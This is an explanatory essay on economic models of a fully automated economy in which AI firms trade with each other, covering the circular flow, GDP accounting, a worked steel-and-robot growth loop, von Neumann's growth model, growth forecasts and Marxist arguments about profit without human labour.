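# Economic models in which AI agents trade with each other and people are not needed

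## What is the circular flow, and what would it mean for people to drop out of it?

Several economic models describe an economy in which AI systems and robots do all or nearly all of the work. They start from the question of who would buy the output if people no longer earned wages. Reich (2026), in *Who’s Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, writes that people deep in the AI business have no answer when asked. The pseudonymous blogger cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, calls the question a fallacy, because AI companies could make things for each other. The two disagree about the circular flow, the loop in which spending by some becomes income for others, who then spend it.

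Four terms come up throughout. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks and can make purchases or sales with little human direction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all or nearly all economically valuable work. Compute is the computing power that AI runs on, and the models treat it as a form of capital, like a factory. The labour share is the part of total income that goes to people for work, which is zero in an economy where AGI has replaced every worker.

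### The textbook loop

Federal Reserve Education's *Federal Reserve Economic Fundamentals*, a high-school course, uses a diner to explain the circular flow. A customer pays for a plate of fries. Alice, the owner, spends the money on potatoes, the server's wages and a loan payment for kitchen equipment, and keeps what is left as profit. The potato farmer then spends his or her share elsewhere, and the cycle starts again.

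In the circular flow model, households and firms trade in two markets. In the market for resources, households sell labour, land, capital and entrepreneurial ability, and firms pay them wages, rent, interest and profit. In the market for goods and services, households spend that income, which firms receive as revenue. Money flows in one direction while goods and resources flow in the other.

Households own everything in this diagram. A company may own a delivery truck, but shareholders own the company, and shareholders live in households. The diagram also has no arrow from one firm to another. The diner buys its potatoes from a farm and its milkshake machine from a manufacturer, and the course handles both purchases by pointing out that some household owns the seller. This shortcut is harmless in a course for teenagers but less so here, because a machine economy would consist of trade between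 firms.

Government and banks add more flows to the loop. In Macmillan's *An Expanded Circular-Flow Diagram*, from an introductory textbook, households pay taxes, receive transfers such as pensions, and spend or save the rest. Banks and financial markets pass the savings on to firms that want to invest, governments that want to borrow, and borrowers abroad. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Circular Flow Model* has the same five groups: households, firms, government, the financial sector and the rest of the world.

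Taxes and saving take money out of the loop between households and firms, while government spending and investment put money back in. Economics Online, a teaching site, gives one firm buying machinery from another as an example of money coming in. So households are not the only customers, even in the version of the circular flow taught in schools.

### Final demand and intermediate purchases

Economists add up a country's output with an identity, an equation that holds by definition:

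GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

Consumption is spending by households. Investment is mostly spending by firms on long-lasting things such as machines, buildings and software. Net exports are exports minus imports. Final demand is the sum of these three and government spending. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Circular Flow* diagram shows final demand alongside income, which consists of wages, interest, rents and profits, since whatever one party spends on final output another party receives.

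Most sales between firms do not appear in the identity because they are intermediate purchases, meaning that the buyer uses up what it bought in making other goods. Counting them separately would count the same output several times. For example, suppose a power company runs on solar panels it already owns and sells $40 of electricity to an AI firm. The AI firm sells $100 of scheduling and bookkeeping services to a robot maker, which builds one robot and sells it for $150.

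| Firm | Pays other firms | Sells for | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| AI firm | $40 | $100 | $60 |
| Robot maker | $100 | $150 | $50 |
| Total | $140 | $290 | $150 |

The three firms' sales total $290, but GDP is $150, which is both the price of the robot and the sum of the value each firm added to its inputs. The robot's price already includes the electricity and the bookkeeping.

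The $150 spent on the robot counts as consumption if a family buys it to do housework, and as investment if the power company buys it to clean solar panels. GDP is the same either way, even though no household buys anything in the second case.

Whether a purchase counts as an input or an investment depends on how long the good lasts. The United Nations' *Production account*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international standard for national accounts, gives electricity as an example of an input that production uses up completely. Under the rule in Statistics Netherlands' *(Intermediate) consumption*, a good that a firm can use in production for at least a year is a fixed asset, and buying one is investment. An AI firm's electricity is therefore an intermediate purchase, and its new robot is an investment.

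Spending on compute can count as either investment or an intermediate purchase. An AI firm that buys chips is investing. If it rents them from a cloud company, the rent is an intermediate purchase, and the cloud company made the investment when it bought the chips. The United Nations standard also treats original software as a fixed asset, which presumably covers a trained AI model.

These rules matter for any claim that firms can replace consumers by selling to each other. A thousand AI firms could trade electricity, data and bookkeeping and add nothing to final demand unless the trade led to a product that somebody bought to consume or keep. In a world with no consumers and no government, investment would be the only final spending left, since net exports cancel out for the world as a whole. GDP would then equal investment, which the accounting identity allows.

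However, the identity cannot show that such an economy would work, because it holds in both booms and slumps. If nobody buys the robot, national accountants count it as an addition to the robot maker's inventories, which is a kind of investment, and the equation still balances. Predicting whether the output will sell requires a theory of why firms and people spend, and the models differ on that theory.

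GDP is also a gross figure, with no deduction for machines wearing out. A machine economy that spent everything on replacing worn-out robots would have a positive GDP each year and a net product of zero. The United Nations chapter says value added should in principle be net, since wear is a cost of production, but keeps the gross measure because wear is hard to estimate and analysts have long used gross figures.

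US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Investment, consumer spending and government spending rose, exports fell, and imports, which the identity subtracts, rose. Commenting on the earlier estimate of 3.4 percent, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) described AI investment as a big contributor but its net effect as more modest, since much of the equipment came from abroad. When a US firm buys a $150 robot from a foreign maker, investment rises by $150 and net exports fall by $150, so US GDP doesn't change.

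### Worker, buyer, owner, citizen

People hold several places in this loop at once, and it is easy to run them together.

People sell their labour as workers. The labour share is the pay that workers in a sector receive, divided by the sector's output in current dollars. FRED's data series *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives the official US measure. It was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level up to then, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The other 47 percent is not all income for the owners of capital. The Tax Foundation (2026) calculates that employees received 50.4 cents of every dollar of gross domestic income in the same quarter, as wages and benefits, and warns that the remaining 49.6 cents do not all go to capital. Some of it is the earnings of the self-employed, for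 instance, which are partly pay for work.

As buyers, people account for most final demand. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Consumer spending pushes US economy up 4.4% in third quarter*. Wages are the largest source of that spending, but they don't cover all of it. Even if employees spent every cent they earned and paid no tax, roughly 20 cents of consumer spending per dollar of GDP would have to come from profits, interest, self-employment, transfers, past savings or borrowing.

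An AI agent can shop for a person without taking over the role of buyer. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses the term "proxy consumer" for an agent that chooses or purchases on a person's behalf. If the agent orders groceries with a family's money, the family is still the buyer, because people lose that role only when the money is no longer theirs.

As owners, people receive profit, interest and rent, and they have a legal say over what firms do. Under the United Nations standard for national accounts, an activity is production only if an "institutional unit" takes responsibility for it and either owns the resulting goods or has a right to payment. The growth of wild fish in international waters is therefore not production, unlike fish farming. A company is an institutional unit, so a fully automated company's output would still count as production, at least as long as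 the law recognised the company. Mao, in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, is less sure that human owners could rely on such legal recognition, because share ownership is, in Mao's account, a human consensus that lasts only while people exist and agree to it.

The last role is that of citizen, who votes, pays tax and receives transfers. Someone with no job and no shares can still be a customer if the government gives them money.

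A modeller can remove people from one of these roles and keep them in the others. A retired person who lives on dividends no longer works but is still a buyer, an owner and a citizen. An economy made up entirely of such people would have a labour share of zero but could have as much consumer spending as ever. If people instead owned all the machines and reinvested every dollar of profit, they would still be owners but no longer buyers. In a closed machine economy, where machines produce everything and the firms running them buy everything, people are neither workers nor buyers, but they may or may not own the firms.

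Much of the disagreement about an economy without people comes from not specifying which role people have lost. In the comments under cousin_it's post, one reader's usual answer to "who will buy the products?" is that robots will build yachts for billionaires, with no need for human workers. Another replies that the robots will build yachts for other robots, with no need for billionaires. In the first story, most people are no longer needed as workers but a few owners remain as customers, while in the second, people have no role at all. An economist could accept the first story and reject the second, and a government might need different measures to prevent each.

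### Two opposed intuitions

One intuition is that the economy would collapse because people without wages could not buy anything. The other is that machines, or the firms that run them, would become the customers instead.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that the people who depend on jobs for income also buy the products, so an automated mass-market economy must eventually decline. Owen McGrann's "Dead Economy Theory", as summarised in ADI Pod's *The Dead Economy Theory*, reaches the same conclusion by starting with a single firm. When a company replaces its staff with AI, its margins widen and its share price jumps. But its former staff were other companies' customers, so once every company has done the same, they have all damaged their own market. McGrann accepts that the AI works and that the investment pays off at first,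 so better technology would not answer his argument. Forecasters do not seem to share the worry. Imas looked at a collection of forecasts of AI-driven growth, and all of them were positive.

The argument assumes that nobody else's spending fills the gap, though its supporters tend to leave this unstated. When a firm cuts its wage bill and its sales hold up, the money it saves goes to its owners or suppliers. If they spend it on yachts or data centres, total spending need not fall. Total spending does fall if they keep the money unspent, and models of falling demand are largely about when that happens.

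For the second view, cousin_it argues that demand by itself is worth nothing. Nobody runs a business feeding lions, because lions will eat all the food they are given but offer little in return. A customer needs something to trade, so an AI company that needs energy and can do useful work qualifies as well as a person does, and perhaps better if it does the same work with fewer resources. If the loop needs an ultimate purpose, cousin_it suggests it could be growth, with companies producing and trading in order to own more land and resources. Rushkoff's *When AIs become consumers* attributes a similar vision to AI billionaires, who, in his account, expect to sell to AIs once people have no wages to spend.

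The example of the lions is a good answer to the view that firms need consumers merely to buy what they produce, but it is weaker evidence that trade between machines would last. Mao, who also thinks the economy could do without human consumers, asks why companies in past slumps did not just invest more and sell to each other when consumption lagged. Mao's answer is that firms stop investing when investment no longer earns a return. If investment is the only final demand, each new robot can earn a return only by helping to make more robots. Whether that can go on indefinitely depends on how many robots a robot can help to build before it wears out.

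## Can machines that buy only from each other keep an economy growing?

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a two-company economy in which robots earn a return only by helping to make more robots. One company uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money, or for the other company's product if the price is low enough. Alexander thought they could get into a stable loop and fill the universe with steel and mining robots, whether or not anybody else wanted either.

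Alexander gave no numbers and did not claim to know whether a whole economy could work this way. But the two companies meet cousin_it's test for a customer. Unlike the lions, the robot maker gives something in exchange for its steel, namely robots that the steel company needs to mine more. The trade can grow if a robot brings in more steel over its working life than the robot maker needs to build another one.

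### The loop in numbers

Suppose a mining company's robot mines 6 tonnes of steel in one period and then breaks down for good. A robot maker turns 4 tonnes of steel into one robot, which is ready one period later. Mining sites and energy are free and unlimited, nobody consumes anything, and both companies put all they have back into production.

At the start of a period the steel company has S tonnes of steel and the robot maker has R robots. They swap the lot. The steel company sends the robots to the mine and the robot maker builds new ones from the steel, so one period later:

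new R = S / 4

new S = 6 × R

In steady growth, both stocks rise by the same factor, a, each period. Then S / 4 = a × R, so the economy holds 4a tonnes of steel per robot, and 6 × R = a × S, so it also holds 6/a tonnes per robot. These amounts are equal only if a² = 1.5, which makes a about 1.225. The economy therefore grows by about 22.5 percent a period and holds about 4.9 tonnes of steel per robot. Since the companies swap all the steel for all the robots, the price of a robot is also about 4.9 tonnes of steel.

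| Period | Robots | Steel (tonnes) | Value of both, in tonnes of steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 490 | 980 |
| 1 | 122 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 150 | 735 | 1,470 |
| 3 | 184 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 225 | 1,102 | 2,205 |

At that price both companies earn the same return. The robot maker turns 4 tonnes of steel into a robot worth 4.9, a profit of 22.5 percent. The steel company gives 4.9 tonnes for a robot that mines 6, also a profit of 22.5 percent. If a robot cost 5.5 tonnes instead, the robot maker would earn 37.5 percent and the steel company only 9 percent, and investors would put more steel into robot making until the price came down. The companies reinvest all their profit, so their growth rate equals their profit rate.

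Mao's condition for firms to keep investing was that investment earns a return. Here it earns 22.5 percent, although robots are used only to mine steel for more robots. Between period 0 and period 1, the economy's stocks also gain 220 tonnes' worth of value after subtracting wear, and all of that gain is investment.

The economy still grows if the companies start away from the steady ratio, but less smoothly. With 100 robots and only 400 tonnes at the start, for example, they have 100 robots and 600 tonnes a period later, then 150 and 600, then 150 and 900. Each stock still grows by half every two periods, but in jumps, and the price of a robot swings between 4 and 6 tonnes.

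An article on the website Resilience argues that without labour and consumers "there can be no capital accumulation in the aggregate". The steel loop is a counterexample, at least if capital means a stock of useful things. The article also argues that machines making machines at no cost would create basically no value, but that claim depends on a theory of where value comes from. The robots in the loop do have a cost, even without wages, because each one takes 4 tonnes of steel that could have gone into another robot.

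### How much the loop can give away

The companies do not have to reinvest everything. If somebody takes a share w of all output each period, the growth factor falls to 1.225 × (1 − w), so growth stops when w reaches about 18.4 percent. Starting from the first row of the table, an owner could take about 110 tonnes of steel and 22 robots at the end of every period, and the companies would begin each new period with the same 490 tonnes and 100 robots. If the owner took 10 percent, the economy would still grow by about 10 percent a period.

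Steel that leaves the loop slows this economy's growth by the same amount whether a family builds a house with it, a government collects it as tax, or it rusts. Human consumption therefore slows growth, which is the reverse of the usual worry that machines need people to spend.

The economy grows only if a robot mines more than 4 tonnes. If the ore gets worse and a robot mines 5 tonnes instead of 6, growth falls to about 12 percent a period. At 4 tonnes the economy stands still, and at 3 tonnes it shrinks by about 13 percent a period, with each company losing 13 percent on whatever it spends. Being more eager to buy would not help, because the companies would be using up more than they made.

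The economy grows much faster if robots last longer. If each robot works for two periods, mining 6 tonnes in each, growth rises from 22.5 percent to about 57 percent a period.

### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann first presented the general case at Princeton in 1932. The English version is von Neumann (1945), *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. In his model, companies make goods mainly from other goods, and two goods may each be used to make the other, directly or indirectly. There may also be more production processes than goods. He asked which processes companies would use, how fast the economy would grow, and what prices and the interest rate would be.

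He assumed constant returns to scale, so doubling all inputs doubles the output. He also assumed that natural resources and labour could expand without limit. Finally, he assumed that nobody consumes anything beyond the workers' "necessities of life", which he counted as inputs to production, and that all other income is reinvested.

Running process i once uses up a quantity aᵢⱼ of good j and produces a quantity bᵢⱼ of it. Let xᵢ be the scale at which companies run process i, yⱼ the price of good j, α the factor by which the whole economy expands each period, and β the interest factor, which is 1 plus the interest rate. The model has two sets of conditions:

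α × Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ, for every good j

β × Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ ≥ Σⱼ bᵢⱼyⱼ, for every process i

The first line means the economy must produce enough of each good to supply the next, larger round of production. If it produces more than enough of some good, that good's price is zero. The second line means no process earns more than the interest rate. If a process earns less, companies do not run it.

Von Neumann proved that these conditions always have a solution and that α and β are equal. His proof that a solution exists is hard, and he had to generalise a theorem in topology for it. The equality is then easy to show, and Fonseca's *Von Neumann System*, a teaching page, does it in a few lines. Multiplying the condition for each good by that good's price and adding up gives the same total on both sides, because the price is zero wherever the two sides differ. So α equals the value of all outputs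 divided by the value of all inputs. Multiplying the condition for each process by its scale and adding up gives the same expression for β.

In the steel loop, the robot maker builds about 1.22 new robots for every robot at the mine. The mine and the robot maker together produce 12 tonnes' worth of goods, 6 of steel and 6 of robots, from inputs worth 9.8. Dividing 12 by 9.8 again gives the growth factor of 1.225. Von Neumann also showed that α is the fastest steady expansion the technology allows, whatever the prices. He noted that α could be below 1, since the available processes "may really be unproductive".

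Suppose a third company could turn steel into yachts. No process uses a yacht as an input, so any yacht is surplus and, under the rule about free goods, has a price of zero. The company would lose the value of all the steel it used, so the model economy builds no yachts. It produces groceries only if workers eat them, because the groceries then count as an input to production. If robots replace the workers, the economy stops producing groceries too.

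Workers therefore have no special place in the model. They are another input that has to be fed, so a robot that runs on electricity can replace a miner who eats bread without changing the mathematics. That makes the model easy to apply to AI, but it also means that von Neumann assumed there were no consumers. The mathematics shows that such an economy can grow at a steady rate if everyone reinvests, but does not explain why they would.

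Fonseca quotes the economist Richard Goodwin, who told fellow economist Joseph Schumpeter in the late 1930s that the paper was "totally unrealistic" and merely ingenious mathematics. Goodwin later called this judgment the greatest intellectual mistake of his career.

Sahil Sharma's *Growth Without Us* (2026) applies von Neumann's model to firms that own AI agents.

### From two goods to 398 industries

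Real production involves thousands of goods, and the real equivalent of the 6 may not be larger than the 4. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, estimates von Neumann's growth rate from US statistics. It starts with tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others. It then adds how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out, and replaces the workers with robots and rented compute.

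In the central case, a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to build. If it does $30 worth of work an hour nearly around the clock, it produces about $260,000 a year and pays for itself in about six weeks. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces over a hundred workers and pays for itself in about a week. The one-week figure depends on an estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates vary by a factor of 10,000.

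These payback times value a robot's work at a human wage, which would have to fall once robots were plentiful. They also leave out everything else a growing economy needs. Robots can dig faster than people, but they still need mines, power stations, steel mills and machine tools, which take much longer to reproduce.

With all of that included, the growth rate is 0.788 a year, which doubles the economy in about ten and a half months. This assumes that factories run longer hours than they do today, though not continuously. If robots and compute each cost ten times as much and factories kept today's hours, the economy would double in just over two years. Even free labour would not make growth unlimited. The highest rate in the results table of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is 1.38 a year, which doubles the economy every six months. According to the paper, these results agree with other estimates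 that assume full automation, including those in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023).

Construction delays slow growth, and the effect is larger when the economy is growing faster. If a project takes two years to build, the rest of the economy more than doubles while the project's money is tied up. By one estimate, robot crews working day and night would finish a factory in three to six months. For comparison, Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Because builders add materials gradually, the average delay would be two or three months.

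The estimate applies to an economy already arranged for growth, and the US economy is far from that. It has too many services and consumer goods and too little mining and heavy industry, because it developed to serve people. The author finds that rearranging it would take several years even with full automation.

### Who would want the growth?

Under the first post of the series, one reader asked why limited human demand would not hold back growth. If the economy doubles every month, the reader asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Another reader replied that factories expanding on an alien planet would not need the native animals to want their products. The first reader was not persuaded. That reader agreed that people who control AI could choose to build statues of a great leader across the solar system, but said this seemed a strange and specific scenario, not the normal continuation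 of today's economy.

Alexander had a similar doubt. The first companies had to sell to people. Later ones could sell to those companies, and others could sell to them in turn, so every chain of sales should lead back to some human want. A rich enough person could pay for a loop of companies that served nobody, but Alexander saw no reason anyone would, and concluded that such loops would form only by accident. Alexander did worry about long chains. If each of a hundred companies gets the next one's needs slightly wrong, the company farthest from the human customer may end up doing something no person wanted.

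A high return is one ordinary reason to set up a loop on purpose. At 22.5 percent a period, every tonne invested becomes about 58 tonnes after twenty periods, so an owner who wants a yacht at that point does better to leave the robots mining until then. The loop has no outside customer in the meantime, even though it is running because someone wants a yacht. Pension funds today reinvest their returns to pay for later spending in much the same way.

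Owners who want to consume along the way slow the growth without stopping it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a standard formula for how much people would choose to save:

g = (G − ρ) / η

Here G is von Neumann's maximum growth rate and g is the growth rate that people would choose. ρ measures their impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. If impatience is small and η is 2, people reinvest about half the profit, and the economy doubles in a little under two years instead of ten and a half months. The formula assumes that people gain something from every further increase in consumption, which the reader with the cars questioned.

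An owner who never plans to spend anything needs another motive. cousin_it suggests territory, and a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests arms races or remaking the world to fit an ideology, neither of which has an upper limit on cost. Any of these motives would create unlimited demand for steel. But they also weaken the claim that the machine economy needs no final demand, because national accounts treat a state that buys weapons as a final buyer, just like a family.

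### Land, energy and minerals

Von Neumann's most clearly unrealistic assumption is that natural resources can expand without limit. Suppose the ground in the steel example has room for only 1,000 robots. Starting from 100, the companies fill it in the twelfth period. From then on, the robots mine 6,000 tonnes a period, and replacing them takes 4,000. The other 2,000 tonnes cannot go into more mining because additional robots would have nowhere to dig.

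If someone has another use for that steel, the landowner can charge up to 2,000 tonnes a period in rent. If nobody does, surplus steel becomes worthless, or the companies leave part of the mine idle. So reinvestment can replace consumer demand only until a fixed resource stops growth, after which demand for the output has to come from somewhere else.

In cousin_it's version, companies compete for land, and people are like the native animals in the video game Factorio, who live among the player's factories. The animals can offer a factory owner a bundle of twigs for the local water, but the owner can earn more by using the water to make goods for other companies. The fixed supply of resources such as land and water would then limit what people could keep for themselves well before it limited the machines.

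*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that over the first several doublings, as miners turn to poorer deposits, each tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc would need two to three times as much equipment, and iron about one and a half times as much. Because mining is a small part of the economy, this would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, from 0.788. One commenter was more concerned about precious metals, calculating that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy.

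Oil is a tighter limit. The world has extracted roughly half of its recoverable oil, and building four times today's capital stock with today's methods would use up most of the rest. At a growth rate of 0.788 a year, a fourfold increase takes less than two years. Coal is plentiful enough, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The author expects a switch to electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants. The author expects that growth would then be slower than with fossil fuels, though the gap would narrow as the costs of solar and nuclear power fall.

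Advanced computer chips may be another limit. A commenter thought doubling their production every year might be the main bottleneck. The author replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs and that companies could make up for long lead times by building more plants. But the author conceded that the problem might not show up in the industry tables, because they group chips into a larger sector.

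In a discussion with readers of their essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) guess that resources will not be the main limit on growth. They argue that shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people used resources more efficiently, found substitutes or got better at mining. One reader replied that for most of history people lived at the limit of what their land could feed. The past two centuries are also weaker evidence for a much faster-growing economy, because economies then took decades to double, which gave people time to find substitutes. An economy that doubles every year would have to find them much faster, though it would also have far more machines to help with the search.

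### An economy without money

Von Neumann wrote that he had "eliminated all monetary complications". A price in his model is a rate of exchange between goods, and every company immediately spends what it receives, so nobody can hoard money.

If the companies traded with money, the steel loop could stall even though its technology still worked. Suppose the robot maker sells its 100 robots for cash and keeps the cash. The steel company then has 490 tonnes it cannot sell, even though the robot maker could turn that steel into robots at a profit of 22.5 percent. A high return makes hoarding less attractive but does not rule it out, particularly if companies doubt that others will keep buying. The model can therefore show that machines are able to supply one another, but it does not cover whether the payments would continue.

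### How fast would growth be?

Sharma's abstract puts growth 10 to 100 times higher. If the baseline is current US growth of about 2 percent a year, that would mean 20 to 200 percent. At 200 percent, the economy would triple every year. That is faster than the central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* but slower than its theoretical limit.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They find 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, but say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. They advise thinking about how rich a country will be and working back to the growth rate. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and multiplying it by ten requires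 16.6 percent. An economy that doubled every year for 15 years would end up about 33,000 times as large.

The two economists also agree with the basic logic of the steel loop. They say that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and that an undergraduate textbook model produces explosive growth once capital replaces labour. But explosive growth requires several conditions at the same time: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on what AI automates, buyers for the output, firms willing to invest, no ruinous AI-driven cyber incidents, and explosive progress in technology as AI takes over research.

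*The AI Industrial Explosion* treats forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen, which would make them claims about technology rather than economics. This is only partly fair to Moll and Imas. Much of their argument is about how slowly automation would spread, but it also concerns demand and investment, which are economic conditions that could fall short even if robots could do every job. Von Neumann's growth rate can't settle whether they would, because it is a maximum that assumes companies sell everything they produce and reinvest all the proceeds.

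An institute at the AI company Anthropic published a more detailed model in September 2026. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out three scenarios up to 2030, without attaching probabilities to them. In the modest scenario, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

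In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Yet wages outside cognitive work are 34 percent higher than they would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that different tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so when AI makes office work cheap, demand rises for the building and repair work that only people can do. They stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

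People remain a scarce input in this economy, but they are not an input in the steel loop. The scenarios are therefore little guide to how fast a closed machine economy could grow, and they do not test whether anyone would buy its output. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that layoffs reduce spending and so cause more layoffs.

Moll has backed the slower view with money. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level up to a year earlier. At these stakes, both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent. The terms count only human beings in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.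 They do not require people to buy any of the output, so growth from American robot companies selling robots only to each other would count too.

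## Can profit and economic value exist without people?

The steel company and the robot maker each earned 22.5 percent a period without employing anyone. Under Karl Marx's theory of value, this is impossible because only human labour creates new value and profit is the part of that value that goes to owners, so an economy without workers has no profit. Several writers have applied this reasoning to AI and concluded that capitalism, at least, cannot do without people.

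Marx's claim is about profit, not output. A robot economy might produce more goods every year while its owners earned nothing, or it might earn them a large profit without improving anyone's life. So it matters whether an argument is about the machines continuing to run, their owners making a profit, or anyone being better off.

### Where profit comes from in Marx's theory

Marx divided the value of a product into three parts:

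value = c + v + s

Constant capital, c, is what a firm spends on the machines and materials it uses up. Variable capital, v, is what it spends on wages. Surplus value, s, is the value that workers add beyond their wages. If they add $80 and earn $40, the surplus value is $40.

In this theory, a machine adds only its own cost to the value of what it makes. A $100 robot that wears out while making chairs adds $100 to their total value, whether it makes ten or a thousand. A better robot makes more chairs, so each chair is worth less.

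heteconomist's *Implications of a Purely Mechanized Economy* applies the theory to an economy with two sectors, one of them fully automated. For simplicity, all machines wear out within the period.

| Sector | Machines and materials (c) | Wages (v) | Surplus value (s) | Value | Selling price | Profit | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 | $125 | $25 | 25% |
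| Mixed | $20 | $40 | $40 | $100 | $75 | $15 | 25% |
| Total | $120 | $40 | $40 | $200 | $200 | $40 | 25% |

The robot sector uses up $100 of robots and materials and pays no wages. Its output has a value of $100, so its owners would make no profit if they sold it at that value.

The mixed sector uses up $20 of machines and materials and pays $40 in wages. Its workers add $80, half of which is surplus value. If the owners sold the output at its value of $100, they would earn $40 on an outlay of $60, or 67 percent.

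Because investing in robots earns nothing while the mixed sector earns 67 percent, investors move their money into the mixed sector until both sectors earn the same rate. Total surplus value is $40 and total outlay is $160, so the common rate is 25 percent. The robot sector's output then sells for $125, and the mixed sector's for $75. The robot owners collect $25 of the $40 in surplus value, although they employ no one.

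In Marx's theory, an almost fully automated AI company draws its profit from workers employed elsewhere, even though no one could see this in its accounts. High profits at such a company would therefore not refute the theory.

The profit depends on the workers in the mixed sector. If that sector shrank to a tenth of its size, surplus value would be $4 on an outlay of $106, and the common profit rate would fall below 4 percent. Without the sector, the rate would be zero, which is why heteconomist concludes that a fully mechanised economy could not be capitalist.

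According to heteconomist, machines, animals and nature all produce physical wealth, and a mechanised economy would still produce more than it uses up. But this surplus would consist of goods rather than value, and owners would have no profit to pursue. People might receive the goods for free, or some authority might still make them work for their share.

The economist Branko Milanović reaches the same limit in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, which also appeared in Jacobin as *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If AI took over the whole economy, the profit rate would tend to zero and owners would stop investing. He expects capitalism to avoid this because automation would increase demand for work that people do better, such as nursing, sport and fine cooking. Profits in the AI sector could then stay high, as they do in the table.

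### An equation for replacing everyone

Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, writes the argument as an equation:

s = e × w × (1 − α) × L

L is the total amount of work, and α is the share of it that AI does. People do the rest for a wage of w per unit, and e is the surplus value they create per dollar of wages. As α approaches 1, surplus value approaches zero.

To get the profit rate, Song divides surplus value by everything that owners have laid out:

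r = s / (c₀ + m × α × L + w × (1 − α) × L)

Here c₀ is the existing machinery and m is the cost of having AI do one unit of work. In a numerical example, the wage is $1, e is 1.2, the existing machinery is worth $40, and there are 100 units of work at the start, growing by 1 percent a period. At first people do all the work, and the profit rate is 120/140, or 86 percent. When AI has become as cheap as a worker, it does 16 percent of the work and the profit rate is 78 percent. When AI does 99 percent of the work, it costs less than one cent per dollar of wages it replaces, but the profit rate has fallen to 4.6 percent.

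Milanović, following earlier Marxists, explains that owners would keep automating even if it ruined their profits, because each owner gains by automating while all of them together lose the labour that their profits came from. Under Song's equation, owners can avoid this loss if new kinds of human work appear faster than AI takes over the old ones.

The equation is not evidence that machines create no value, because Song assumes this from the start. The equation makes surplus value proportional to human work, so surplus value must be zero when no people work. Song openly calls this a "strict value-theoretic assumption".

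Marxists disagree about why labour should be special. Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, defends the claim that human labour alone is the ultimate cause of profit, on the grounds that only people can work harder or find smarter ways to work. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) disputes this and says Wright badly misrepresents Marx. Wright's argument is also weak when applied to AI, since an AI agent that found better ways to work would seem to create value too. heteconomist avoids this problem by arguing that even robots that learn and get smarter add no value, because what their owners pay for them reflects the cost of making them, not how much they produce.

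However, in Marx's own account, employers pay workers roughly what it costs to keep them working, and the workers produce more than that. A robot that takes four tonnes of steel to build and produces six also gives back more than went into it. Economists have proved that in any economy with a physical surplus, one can pick steel or electricity instead of labour and show that it is "exploited" in Marx's sense. So the calculation alone gives no reason to trace profit to labour rather than to some other input. A Marxist can reply that value is a relationship between people, in which steel has no part, but this makes the link between labour and value more a matter of definition than a discovery about machines.

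### Profit from machines alone

In the late 1890s, the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev imagined an economy in which machines made all products with no living labour. He held that the owners would earn a profit no different in essence from that of the capitalists of his time, as long as the machines produced more machines than they used up. Kliman (2007) quotes these passages in *Reclaiming Marx's Capital*.

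Kliman, who rejects the argument, gives a simple version. Four machines wear out in making five new ones. If p is the price of a machine and r the profit rate, then:

5p = 4p + r × 4p

Dividing by p gives r = 1/4, or 25 percent. The profit rate depends only on the physical surplus of one machine for every four.

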